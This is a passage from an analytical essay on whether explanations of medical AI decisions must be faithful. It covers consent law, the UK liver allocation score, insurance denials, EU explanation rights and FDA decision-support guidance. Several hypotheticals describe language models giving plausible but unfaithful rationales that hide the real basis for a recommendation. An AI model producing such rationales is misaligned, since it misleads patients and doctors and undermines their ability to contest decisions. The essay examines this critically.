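But only part of the second AI's explanation is false. Chemotherapy does cause nausea and mouth sores, as Hal's doctor can confirm, but these side effects didn't lead to the recommendation. If Hal decided because of the side effects, his consent seems valid, because he knew what both options involved and judged them by his own values. He would also have little basis for an ordinary informed-consent claim in the United States, since no undisclosed risk came true.

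His consent is more doubtful if the false claim helped to persuade him. Suppose he was undecided, and chose palliative care because he wrongly believed that software trained on thousands of patients had weighed these side effects and reached the same conclusion. He would have counted this as independent support for his choice. One way to test his consent is to ask whether he would have chosen the same treatment without the false claim. If not, his consent is defective even though the treatment is right. The same kind of claim could have persuaded him to accept a treatment that was wrong for him.

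The badminton may also be relevant. If the estimate of six extra months comes from clinical trials, Hal can ignore how the software reached its recommendation. But if it comes from the same model, the badminton is a reason to doubt the estimate too, and Hal might choose differently if chemotherapy could give him two years. A patient may therefore need to know how a model reached its recommendation when the facts he is relying on came from the same model.

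The second AI can easily avoid the false claim by writing "Reasons to choose palliative care include..." without saying what produced the recommendation. It should also make the best case for chemotherapy, because a language model can argue convincingly for either option, and laypeople tend to follow a written explanation even when the advice is wrong. Muralidharan and colleagues propose that the second AI offer several justifications, but all for the treatment that the first AI recommended.

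If Hal asks what led to the recommendation, his doctor should tell him about the badminton, or say she doesn't know. Cohen thinks that falsely denying to a patient who asks that AI was used might support a consent claim, and inventing an account of the AI's reasons seems little better. The law on this is unsettled. At least one American court rejected a consent claim from a patient whose doctor had given misleading answers about his own qualifications, though it suggested the patient might be able to sue for fraud.

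### Duties to disclose the use of AI

Some laws now require disclosure of AI whether or not consent law does. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system (Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*). This would cover a chatbot that asked the woman with chest pain about her symptoms, but it doesn't seem to cover software that only her doctor used.

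Italy's Law 132 of 2025 is broader. Article 7 gives patients a right to know when their care involves AI, so an Italian hospital should tell the woman about the software even if she never sees it. However, under the published text, *L 23.09.25, n.132* (2025), the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU's Act. How the two provisions fit together is unclear. One possible reading is that the limit protects the companies that supply AI systems, while Article 7 governs what doctors and hospitals owe their patients.

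A doctor can disclose using AI without disclosing the AI's reasoning. If a doctor told the widower, "We used AI to help plan your treatment", he would still not know that it had ranked his options by survival. Cohen imagines a consent form that mentions "supervised and unsupervised machine learning" among the doctor's many sources, and calls this an empty ritual. Longer disclosures can make it harder for patients to pick out the risks that matter, and may put some people off good advice.

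Santangelo and colleagues recommend telling patients more when AI has more influence on their care. If a system meaningfully affects a diagnosis or the choice of treatment, patients should be told what it is for, what its important limitations are and that it can be wrong. They should also get the doctor's own assessment alongside the system's estimate. The most useful part for the widower would be a plain statement of what the system was designed to maximise.

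Full disclosure doesn't make a bad system acceptable. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) call on bioethicists to separate respect for patients' autonomy from the duties to benefit them and treat them justly. Telling the woman with chest pain that the hospital has never tested the model on its own patients is honest, but it doesn't make the model's 20% estimate more reliable.

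## Decisions that must be justified to the patient who loses by them

The widower with cancer could look at the software's ranking and still choose the second treatment. Patients have no such choice when a hospital offers the liver to someone else, an insurer stops paying for a nursing home, doctors withdraw life support against a family's wishes, or a psychiatrist detains a man who wants to go home. These people can only contest the decision, and to do that they need to know its real basis. If they are given a sensible reason that played no part in the decision, they may spend their appeal disproving that reason instead of the real one.

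The argument from treatment thresholds doesn't settle most of these cases. It was about weighing benefit and harm to the same patient, but here one person usually loses so that others can gain.

### The argument from procedural fairness

Rueda and colleagues agree with London about accuracy when only outcomes matter, but they think fairness also depends on how people reach a decision. On their account, a fair procedure lets people see the grounds for a decision, check that nothing irrelevant or biased affected it, and hold someone responsible. People can't do these things if nobody can explain the model, so Rueda and colleagues conclude that allocating livers with an opaque model is procedurally unfair even when its predictions are excellent.

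Many countries rank patients for liver transplants by a score called MELD, which is based on three blood tests, so a patient can see why someone else ranked above her. A neural network can match donors to recipients more accurately, but it can't show how much each factor counted. Even if its developers leave out ethnicity and home address, the network may still partly infer them from combinations of clinical facts.

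Procedure clearly matters. If a surgeon gave a liver to a friend, the other patients would have a complaint even if the friend happened to be the patient who would benefit most.

It is less clear how much explanation a fair procedure needs. Rueda and colleagues accept that opacity matters less when there are three livers and three suitable patients, because nobody goes without. They also cite citizens' juries in which most members preferred accuracy to explainability for allocating kidneys, though not for criminal justice. Jurors who don't know whether they will ever need a kidney are well placed to choose a general rule, but a patient who has just been passed over under that rule may still want to check that the hospital applied it correctly.

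The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people can't check an opaque model without explanations of its individual outputs. Perhaps a health service could just publish its rules and audit the results, without explaining each output. The UK has tried something close to this with a formula much simpler than a neural network.

### How the UK scores patients for livers

Until March 2018, a donated liver in the UK usually went first to the local transplant centre, which gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, now offers most livers from donors who died by brain-stem criteria to named patients anywhere in the country. For each liver, a computer calculates every eligible patient's Transplant Benefit Score:

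score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both figures cover only the next five years. NHS Blood and Transplant describes the score as the area between two survival curves over that period. The first version used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. The version in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) uses 16 and 6 respectively, including the patient's age, several blood tests and the donor's cause of death.

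The five-year limit has a large effect on younger patients. Researchers modelled the score for 1,808 patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit. The older and younger groups had equally severe liver disease on the usual measures but very different scores. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
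| Expected days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores differ slightly from the gaps between the first two rows because medians don't subtract exactly.)

Most people of any age who get a new liver live for five years (about 1,826 days), so the two groups differ by only 26 days with a transplant. Without one, they differ by 598 days. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without a transplant, although it was introduced mainly to take account of survival afterwards as well.

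Suppose a transplant would let a 65-year-old live 12 more years instead of 1, and a 30-year-old live 35 more years instead of 4. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 31 years and the older one 11. But in the first five years, the younger patient gains 1 year and the older one 4, so the liver goes to the older patient if only those five years count.

This result could be defended, since giving priority to whoever would die soonest is a respectable principle, and a younger patient who can wait may get another offer. But the developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period, not on principle. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group had warned that the limit would understate what younger people stood to gain.

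Narayanan and colleagues retell the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whom the *Financial Times* interviewed in 2023. She found out by accident that the score existed. Her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and there was no appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

Younger patients waited longer for a liver than patients over 60. TechInformed, citing a BBC report, gives the average difference as 156 days. But a liver specialist exaggerated in telling the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 in other ways.

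### What the formula let critics find

Meredith learned how much her age affected her score from an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. They could build it because the score is a fixed formula. Users could change only a patient's age and see how the score changed.

Suppose the health service had instead sent her a letter written by a language model: "We offered this liver to another patient because your condition is more stable and they are expected to gain more from a transplant." The letter could be entirely true by the score's definition of gain, and her doctor could confirm that her blood tests were stable. But neither she nor her doctor would learn that the calculation left out everything after the fifth year, which was her best ground for complaint.

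A second, stranger fault was that the score predicted a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer, as Narayanan and colleagues explain. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues used this fault to argue for more transparency. During the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. A letter telling one of them that other patients had a more urgent need would have sounded reasonable, since that is what the formula had calculated.

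But reading the formula was not enough to expose this fault, because the developers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different data, and the numbers in each looked plausible. It appeared only when someone ran simulated patients through both models. Outsiders could have found the same fault in an opaque model if they could have run it as often as they liked. So the critics benefited at least as much from access to the formula as from its simplicity.

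Even a complete list of the factors and their weights can draw attention away from the most important choice, which is what the score predicts. Narayanan and colleagues note that public descriptions of the score emphasized the facts it used. The age problem arose mainly because the score predicted survival over five years instead of a lifetime.

NHS Blood and Transplant revised the score in October 2022, partly to correct how it scored cancer patients. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were already in hospital. It also set up a review of the whole scheme. In a joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups complained that the weight of each factor was still unclear. They asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for it to include patients' quality of life. One patient who had a transplant at 27 had secretly planned to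 end their life if waiting became any worse.

PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, received the review's draft report. Its statement *NLOS* (September 2025) says the draft recommended a simpler score that does not use unadjusted age, a calculator open to patients and doctors, and an appeals process. The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had not happened. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who wrote about the cancer fault, would help lead the changes.

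### Can rules and audits replace reasons?

One part of the British scheme supports the view that fairness doesn't always require reasons specific to the patient. For most livers, the computer first chooses at random between two lists. It sends 90% to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, ranked by score, and 10% to patients with less common problems, such as unbearable itching, ranked mostly by how long they have waited. When a liver goes to the other list, a patient misses it because of the draw and not because of anything about her. She has no reason to feel cheated, provided the draw was honest and she could have read the rule beforehand.

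Audits can also reveal harm to groups that no single case shows, such as how rarely people with cancer got livers.

However, an audit covers only the outcomes someone has chosen to measure. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 6% to 12% of patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Survival in the year after a transplant did not change significantly. These results are reassuring about deaths, but they don't show whether the scheme is fair to younger patients. The scheme is fairer in one respect, because it made death rates on the list more equal between age groups. But younger patients have a good complaint if fairness is judged by waiting time or years of life lost. Someone still has to decide which measure matters and justify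 that choice to the patients who lose by it.

Audits also miss mistakes about individuals. Suppose a clerk records a patient's bilirubin, a blood marker that rises as the liver fails, as 38 instead of 380. The patient drops down the transplant list and someone else gets the liver. One error among a thousand patients will hardly affect any national statistic. The patient needs to see the data used for her score to find the error, and she needs the score recalculated with the right number to prove that it mattered.

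With a fixed formula, the published rule and the patient's own data together are a faithful rationale, so there is less need to choose between published rules and individual reasons. A neural network's code would not help her in the same way, but the hospital could still show her the inputs, correct the bilirubin and run the network again. If she would then have come first, she has shown that the error changed the decision, and nobody has had to explain the network's internal workings.

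Rueda and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too strong. A patient passed over for a liver needs to know what the system was designed to maximise, which facts about her it used, and whether correcting them would have changed the result. The institutional explanation that Rueda and colleagues fall back on for opaque algorithms is weaker than this and would not have revealed the wrong bilirubin value.

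A patient who has a network rerun can test only the facts she thinks to question, a limit that a formula doesn't have. She would be unlikely to suspect that a combination of blood tests had served as a proxy for her neighbourhood, so auditors would have to check for that.

Another safeguard is to leave some decisions to doctors. Transplant centres still choose who gets most livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and PSC Support reports that this has helped some patients whom the national score disadvantages. It helps because doctors can notice things the formula leaves out. But a patient whom her own centre passes over has no formula to check, so she may know less about the reason than a patient ranked by the score.

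### Prognosis or rationing

When doctors call a treatment futile, they mean that it can't achieve anything worthwhile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) explains that they don't all mean the same thing by this. Some mean that the treatment is very unlikely to work. Others mean that it might work but would leave the patient with too poor a life. And some tell a family that nothing more can be done when the main reason for not treating the patient is that the treatment costs too much or someone else needs the bed.

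Each reason calls for a different challenge. If the doctors think a man will die whatever they do, his family can ask for a second opinion. If they think his quality of life would be too poor, the family can describe what he valued. If the reason is money, his chance of survival may not be in dispute, and the family can ask whether the hospital treats other patients like him, or whether another hospital would take him. If the hospital is rationing treatment but tells the family it is futile, they will argue about his chance of survival instead of the rationing, and lose the argument.

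Software could make this confusion worse by combining the reasons into one number. Prince and colleagues describe an index that would rank patients by their chance of success, rank them separately by cost, and multiply the two ranks. A hospital could, for example, rank the best chance and the lowest cost first, and treat only patients whose index is below 50.

| | Rank for chance of success | Rank for low cost | Index |
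|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 2nd | 30th | 60 |
| Second patient | 30th | 2nd | 60 |

Both patients miss the cut-off by the same amount, the first because of cost and the second because of prognosis. "Low priority after considering prognosis and resources" would be true but wouldn't help either family understand the decision. Showing the families the two ranks would reveal the actual reason, even if nobody could explain how the model predicted survival.

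Prince and colleagues recognise that opaque AI is a particular problem here, because families and doctors often come into conflict over a lack of openness about the real reason for stopping treatment. But they would not rule it out, arguing, like London, that better predictions may be worth some loss of transparency. They also suggest that explanations matter less if a doctor or another AI can supply a rationale afterwards. That suggestion suits these disputes poorly, because a doctor who says "futile" but means "too expensive" is already supplying a rationale afterwards.

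The point about accuracy is stronger when the dispute really is about prognosis. A family might reasonably accept a well-tested estimate that only 2% of such patients survive, without knowing how the model produced it. But these estimates are unusually hard to test, because a prediction of death can be self-fulfilling.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients would survive with full treatment, but a model gives all 100 a 2% chance of surviving with it. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90 patients, who all die, and keep treating the other 10, of whom 2 survive. The overall survival rate is 2%, as predicted, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it understated the chance of surviving with treatment by a factor of ten.

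Prince and colleagues propose giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and looking at patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. In this example, 2 of those 10 patients survived, which gives the correct 20%. With real patients, 10 would be too few, and doctors may have kept treating the ones who looked strongest. A family facing a 2% estimate should therefore ask how many patients like their relative received full treatment in the data used to produce it.

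AI may also supply another reason for stopping, that the patient would have wanted it. Relatives guess a patient's wishes wrongly in a third to a half of cases, and some researchers have proposed software that would predict those wishes from the patient's own writing. Any hospital that presents such a prediction to a family should say what it was based on. A son could reasonably accept a prediction based on his father's emails about dying, but object to one based mainly on what other men of 80 tend to choose.

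### Refusals of insurance cover

Whether an American insurer's decision is legal can depend on the real reason for it. Suppose an 80-year-old woman goes to a nursing home after breaking her hip. Software compares her with similar patients and predicts that she will need 16 days there, and on day 17 her insurer stops paying. The insurer writes to her that she can now walk 50 feet with a frame and no longer needs daily skilled care.

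She may be able to walk 50 feet. But if she has Medicare Advantage, the private form of Medicare, federal rules require the insurer to base its decision on her own circumstances. The Medicare agency wrote in February 2024 guidance that insurers may use algorithms to help decide coverage, but can't end payment based on a predicted length of stay alone. If the insurer stopped paying because the 16 days had run out, and someone then searched her notes for a reason, the insurer would have broken the rules, and the true medical fact in the letter would conceal that.

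In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth relied on an algorithm called nH Predict to end payment for nursing care, against the advice of patients' doctors. The company denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead, partly because the company's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true. To prove them, the families need evidence of how the company reached its decisions, which the letters it sent can't provide.

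California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Any AI tool an insurer uses in its reviews must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the tool. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own restrictions on such software in 2025.

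These laws leave two gaps. SB 1120 gives patients no right to learn what the software recommended or why, although California separately requires insurers to give clinical reasons for a denial. And a doctor's signature doesn't prove that the doctor made the decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected computer-flagged claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A letter giving the physician's reasons for one of those denials could not have faithfully described how a physician reasoned about the claim.

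A useful denial letter would state whether software recommended the refusal, what the software predicted, and what the reviewing doctor added. The woman with the broken hip could then see the 16-day prediction and ask her own doctor to explain why she is recovering more slowly than most people.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European law comes closer to requiring a faithful account. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had found she couldn't afford it. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this right entitled her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

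The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation written afterwards. The court also held that a complicated formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. It suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. The same kind of test would have helped the patient whose bilirubin was recorded wrongly. If a company says the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

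This right covers only decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. It doesn't cover a decision a doctor makes by considering a risk score along with her own examination, but it may apply if she nearly always does what the score indicates, because the court held in an earlier credit case that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

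Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if the decision isn't fully automated. The decision must also significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The systems covered include those that public bodies use to judge whether people qualify for healthcare, those that set prices for health insurance, and those that triage emergency patients.

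Article 86 has large gaps. It does not cover software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. It apparently also does not cover software that a private insurer uses to reject a claim, since the only insurance uses the Act mentions are risk assessment and pricing. An explanation of the AI's "role" could also be as brief as "the system produced a score, which a doctor considered."

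The starting date is also uncertain. Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postpones the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules but depends on them to define which systems are high-risk. A patient who relies on it before December 2027 will probably face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

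### Detention and treatment without consent

Psychiatric detention has the oldest rules requiring reasons. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to promptly tell people why they are being detained, and lets those people ask a court to release them. In *R (Wooder) v Feggetter* (2002), the English Court of Appeal held that a doctor who approves medicating a detained patient against his will must give written reasons, which the patient should normally be able to see.

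Suppose software estimates that a man has a 30% chance of seriously hurting someone, and a psychiatrist detains him. Her report, which a language model drafted, says that he has missed appointments and stopped taking his tablets. Both are true, but the score was high mainly because his file contains a police record of an assault that his brother committed. His lawyer could show that he missed the appointments because the clinic had moved, but he would stay in hospital because the report doesn't mention the police record, which is what the lawyer needed to challenge.

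Good calibration would not resolve his complaint. If the 30% is accurate for people with files like his, 70 of every 100 would not have hurt anyone, and he is entitled to argue that he is one of them. He would want to dispute the assault first, so he has to know that it counted toward the estimate.

The psychiatrist could avoid the problem by examining him, stating her own evidence and leaving the score out of her decision. The tribunal could then question her about everything she relied on. If the score influenced her, she should say so, and the hospital should give his lawyer the data behind it and rerun the software with the assault left out of that data. If the hospital can't do that, the tribunal can't test the score and should give it no weight.

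## What medical device regulators require

A tribunal can refuse to rely on a score that nobody can test, but only after someone has used it on a patient. Regulators can act earlier by deciding what a company must prove before it sells the software. In the United States, those requirements depend partly on whether doctors can review the reasons for the software's advice.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software intended for diagnosis or treatment can count as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software through the 21st Century Cures Act. A company can sell exempt software without first showing the FDA any evidence that it works.

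### Four conditions for exemption

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
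4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them when she makes a decision about a patient.

Software that analyses images, such as the hip fracture network or the mole classifiers, is a device regardless of how well it explains its outputs. The penicillin alert qualifies for the exemption. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the four conditions, lists drug allergy warnings as an example of exempt software. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

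The fourth condition, independent review, depends on what the software allows a doctor to do and what its maker intends, not on what doctors actually do. Exempt software would not become a device even if a doctor accepted every recommendation within two seconds.

### What the software should disclose

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give doctors several kinds of information so that they can review the basis for a recommendation. The table shows what this information could look like for an invented tool that estimates the risk of a heart attack over the next ten years.

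| What to disclose | What the tool might tell a doctor |
|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | For family doctors planning prevention in adults aged 40 to 75 who have never had a heart attack |
| Inputs and how to obtain them | Weight, smoking history, and blood pressure measured at rest within the past year |
| Method and data, in plain language | A statistical model fitted to the records of 60,000 patients at 14 clinics, few of them under 45 |
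| Validation results | Tested on 9,000 patients at other clinics, where it overestimated risk in women |
| What is unknown about this patient | No smoking history on record, so the estimate assumes she has never smoked |

These are recommendations, so a developer can choose another approach if it lets doctors review the basis for the software's output. Most of the rows resemble the institutional explanation that Theunissen and Browning propose, and only the last row concerns the individual patient.

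The FDA also thinks a doctor benefits from seeing how the software applied its logic to her patient. One of its examples of exempt software lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match a guideline's criteria for each.

Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, includes another example, which fails the independent review condition. This software suggests what to do after a routine mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Doctors have time to review its suggestions, but they don't know which parts of the record it uses, whether its developers tested it on separate data from patients like theirs, or what "the key variables that influenced the recommendations" were.

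### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA regarded such software as a device and expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The law firm Covington points out that this was hard to comply with when good practice allowed only one option.

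The FDA still thinks that this software fails the condition about recommendations, but it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from the law firm Cooley, describes such software as exempt, which isn't quite right. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA can withdraw this leniency.

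The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" either. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Doctors often disagree about which antibiotic to prescribe, so the FDA seems to interpret the phrase generously.

The FDA has also relaxed its policy on probabilities. In 2022 it treated any risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which made the software a device. The new guidance gives examples of risk scores that the FDA will not regulate, including one that predicts heart disease and one that estimates the chance of dying within a year of a lung transplant.

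Gonzalez and Newberger worry that poorly validated risk scores could harm patients. The worry seems justified, because independent review gives little protection against a wrong probability. As with the clot estimate, a doctor can check the facts behind the number but not the number itself. She would have to rely on the company's validation results, which the FDA would not have checked.

The FDA also changed the basis for its rule on urgent decisions. The 2022 guidance put the rule under the condition about recommendations, and critics objected that that part of the law doesn't mention urgency. The FDA now bases the rule on independent review, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time for it, and adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Software for urgent decisions still counts as a device, so the change makes little practical difference.

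Covington criticizes the FDA for never defining "time-critical". Software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours is a device, while software that predicts death within 90 days of a transplant may be exempt from the rules. Developers can't be sure whether the rules cover software that predicts what will happen in the next week.

Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The FDA could have cited much better evidence from more recent experiments, in which radiologists and doctors trained in using AI did much worse when its advice was wrong. But those experiments did not compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones, so they don't show that urgency makes automation bias worse.

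The guidance also mentions AI only in passing, as one of several methods that a developer might describe to doctors, although the FDA's commissioner presented the guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI. Covington notes that the FDA didn't explain how a chatbot for doctors could meet the conditions, and announced no new policy on symptom checkers or other tools for patients.

### Can a language model's rationale be the basis?

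Suppose a man with high blood pressure has a routine appointment, and a language model reads his record. It recommends replacing his lisinopril with losartan because he has developed a dry cough, a common side effect of lisinopril that losartan seldom causes. It quotes the note about the cough and a passage from a guideline. His doctor has plenty of time to check both quotes and finds them accurate. But the model actually chose losartan because a cardiologist had suggested it in an old letter, which the rationale doesn't mention.

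A doctor who has reviewed the evidence for a recommendation has reviewed its basis if "basis" means that evidence, but not if it means whatever led the software to make the recommendation.

Much of the guidance suggests that checking the evidence is enough. The FDA wants doctors to rely on their own judgment, and this doctor can do so because the argument for losartan is good. The FDA also accepts published guidelines and reports of clinical studies as a basis for a recommendation, and allows complex or proprietary software to qualify.

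The mammogram example suggests that doctors need to know how the output arose. A variable that "influenced" a recommendation helped cause it, as the cardiologist's letter did in this case.

For most of the exempt software in its examples, the FDA didn't have to choose between requiring evidence that doctors can check and requiring an account of what produced the output. A program that matches patients to a guideline's criteria can show doctors the criteria it applied, which serve as both. A language model, however, can quote a guideline that had no effect on its answer.

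If the FDA insisted on knowing what influenced the output, hardly any language model could qualify based on its own rationale, because developers have no reliable way to show that the facts in the rationale influenced the output. If checking the evidence is enough, a checkable argument could qualify even if it is not faithful.

The second interpretation fits the purpose of the law better, at least for a recommendation like losartan, because a doctor who has checked a complete argument for a drug is no longer relying primarily on the software. But the argument must be complete. Both lisinopril and losartan can raise blood potassium, which can be dangerous. If the man's last potassium result was already high and the rationale left it out, the advice could be unsafe even if every sentence in the rationale were true. The FDA partly covers this by saying that recommendations should not be based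 on inputs that leave out material information. A rationale should therefore also include the main reasons against the advice.

Accepting checkable arguments also creates a bad incentive, because a company that adds a convincing rationale might avoid having to prove to the FDA that its software's recommendations are good.

The FDA could reduce this risk by testing whether doctors can use the rationale to catch mistakes. Suppose a developer plants errors in eight of 40 recommendations. If doctors typically reject seven of the eight and accept nearly all of the correct ones, they seem able to review the basis for the recommendations. But if they accept six of the eight, they are not reviewing it effectively, even if they say it is clear. The FDA says some developers may need to do usability testing for this condition, but doesn't say what they should measure.

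### Evidence of performance instead of reasons

Companies can still sell software that fails one of the conditions, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Unless the device is low-risk, the company usually has to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which don't use generative AI.

In April 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. Clinic staff get a recommendation on whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and no doctor has to interpret the photograph. In a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software detected 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and gave the correct result for 89.5% of the others. Nobody had to explain why it referred one patient and not another. The company tested the software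 in the kind of clinic that would use it, which is a good way to discover problems like the poor photographs that Google's software could not assess in Thailand.

A patient can't tell from these percentages alone how likely it is that her own referral is correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients at a clinic have the disease. The software would refer about 87 of them, along with about 95 of the 900 healthy patients, so 48% of the referrals would be correct. If 300 of the 1,000 had the disease, 78% of the referrals would be correct. Even if the FDA has authorised the software, a clinic that wants a calibrated probability has to know how common the disease is among its own patients.

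The FDA has not yet decided what evidence to require for generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no rules and doesn't settle when generative AI software counts as a device. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years.

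According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA would require more evidence for software that directs or takes action, and for software whose errors would do more harm. The agency suggests testing devices in up to ten areas, including whether they recognise emergencies, work equally well for different groups of patients, and express appropriate uncertainty. False confidence would count as a safety failure. None of the ten areas covers whether a device's rationale is faithful.

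Developers would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. They might run the software on past patients' records, or in a working hospital with its output hidden from doctors. Riskier devices might need a study in which doctors use the output to treat patients.

Regulators can defensibly leave out faithfulness if they want to know whether a device gives good advice, because a device can give good advice with a false rationale. But the rationale also affects what doctors do, and if it makes them accept more of the device's mistakes, a test of the advice alone will miss the harm. The FDA wants to evaluate the finished product that users see, so it could ask developers to compare doctors who see the rationale with doctors who see only the advice.

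The FDA is also considering whether to accept less certainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device companies, favours this because monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted and would cost developers less than large studies before launch. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, despite earlier guidance that allowed it.

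Its reluctance seems wise for devices that doctors can't review. Evidence of performance can replace reasons only if someone has collected it. Under the proposed trade, doctors treating the first patients might have neither a faithful rationale nor good evidence that the device works. Monitoring can also mislead once doctors start acting on the predictions.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is a good argument against relying too heavily on independent review, which leaves each doctor to find the mistakes.

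Some products avoid the choice between reasons and performance. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for its decisions. As with the Wells score, anyone with access to the protocol can follow its steps to see why it gave a particular answer, but the manufacturer still has to show that the protocol works.

### Urgent decisions

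The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm. The software that estimated the chest pain patient's risk of a clot would probably be a device too. The FDA's closest example is software that uses heart tracing reports and blood tests to find patients who may be having a heart attack. It is a device even though it analyses only information already in the record.

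A company therefore can't avoid the device rules for urgent decisions by adding a rationale, even a faithful one. This seems right, because busy senior doctors would hardly have had time to read a rationale for every low sepsis score, including the one for the woman taking a beta-blocker. Testing the software beforehand on patients like her would have been more useful.

The rule protects patients only if companies follow it. Epic's sepsis model, which missed many septic patients, had no FDA clearance when hospitals adopted it.

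Evidence of overall performance also doesn't prevent double counting. Even if the FDA cleared a language model with calibrated estimates, the doctor treating the man with the swollen calf still wouldn't know whether the 10% estimate already included the swelling. The FDA could require the developer to publish how well the estimates are calibrated for patients with swollen calves. A developer could do this for a few common and important findings, but not for everything a doctor might notice.

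### The joint principles and the EU's AI Act

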